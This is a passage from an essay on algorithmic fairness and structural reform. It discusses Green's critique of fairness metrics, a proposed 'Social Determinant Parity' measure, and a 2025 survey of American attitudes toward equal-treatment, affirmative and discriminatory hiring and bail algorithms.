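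Kleinberg and his three co-authors also argue, in a passage Green quotes, that algorithms can "be a positive force for social justice" because using them requires people to state trade-offs explicitly. Green replies that this clarifies only the choices someone has put into the model. A court can calculate exactly how many people it would jail at each risk threshold without considering whether to offer them treatment. He also rejects the assumption that the only alternative to a flawed algorithm is a flawed human making decisions under the same policy.

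The argument about detection is a good reason not to remove every algorithm and return to unrecorded human judgment. But detection depends on access, which the applicants suing Workday have struggled to get. Even with full access, an investigator may find that a model accurately reflects unequal schools, and the developer can't repair those.

### Deciding what counts as success

A developer can measure whether error rates are equal, but someone trying to end a social hierarchy may never be able to say how much progress they have made, and can explain every disappointing result by saying that the hierarchy survived. Green concedes that his questions have no neutral or objective answers and that his method is not a precise plan. To choose between reforms, he borrows three tests from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (whether a change is desirable, whether it would work and whether anyone could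 get it adopted), but people can easily disagree about all three.

Supporters of structural reform can answer that fairness measures also conflict with one another, so a developer who reports only one has already made a contested choice. Particular reforms have results that anyone can check. For example, a court that stops jailing people for minor charges can compare the numbers of missed hearings, rearrests and lost jobs before and after the change.

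Tang and colleagues suggest a new measure, "Social Determinant Parity", which would track differences in outcomes between more and less deprived areas over time. It would have detected the delay in breast screening. But the figures for an area can improve because its residents have changed. If technology workers replaced people like Mandy, the neighbourhood's average income would rise while she was looking for a shelter. Researchers would need to follow the same people when they move.

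The objection therefore applies more strongly to the general aim of ending hierarchy than to individual reforms. Reformers can answer much of it by stating in advance which results would count as failure.

### Public support for affirmative algorithms

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that advise on hiring or bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated similar people equally regardless of group, some that it favoured historically marginalised people over others with similar records, and some that it favoured historically privileged people. A control group was not told whom, if anyone, the algorithm favoured.

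Participants liked the equal-treatment algorithm best in both hiring and bail decisions, and their politics made no difference to how they rated it. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, the clear division over the affirmative algorithm was by race, with white participants less favourable than others. Participants overall judged it as harshly as the discriminatory bail algorithm.

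Telling people that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust made no significant difference. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were indeed more likely to name several marginalised groups, but 81.6% of all participants named racial minorities. Many of those who disliked the affirmative algorithm therefore probably accepted that these minorities had suffered injustice but still did not want software to favour them.

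This suggests that algorithmic reparation will have trouble winning political support, at least when its supporters describe it as favouring one group over another. Reparation could still be just, since majorities have often opposed measures that justice required. The participants leaned somewhat liberal and were reacting to short descriptions rather than to systems they had used.

Lima and colleagues did not ask about reforms such as jailing fewer people, funding poor schools or sending a clinic to an area where people are screened late. These reforms would help disadvantaged groups without ranking any individual by race, so they might attract wider support. But they would also cost public money, and redistribution, which Narayanan describes as unpopular, could meet as much opposition as affirmative algorithms do.
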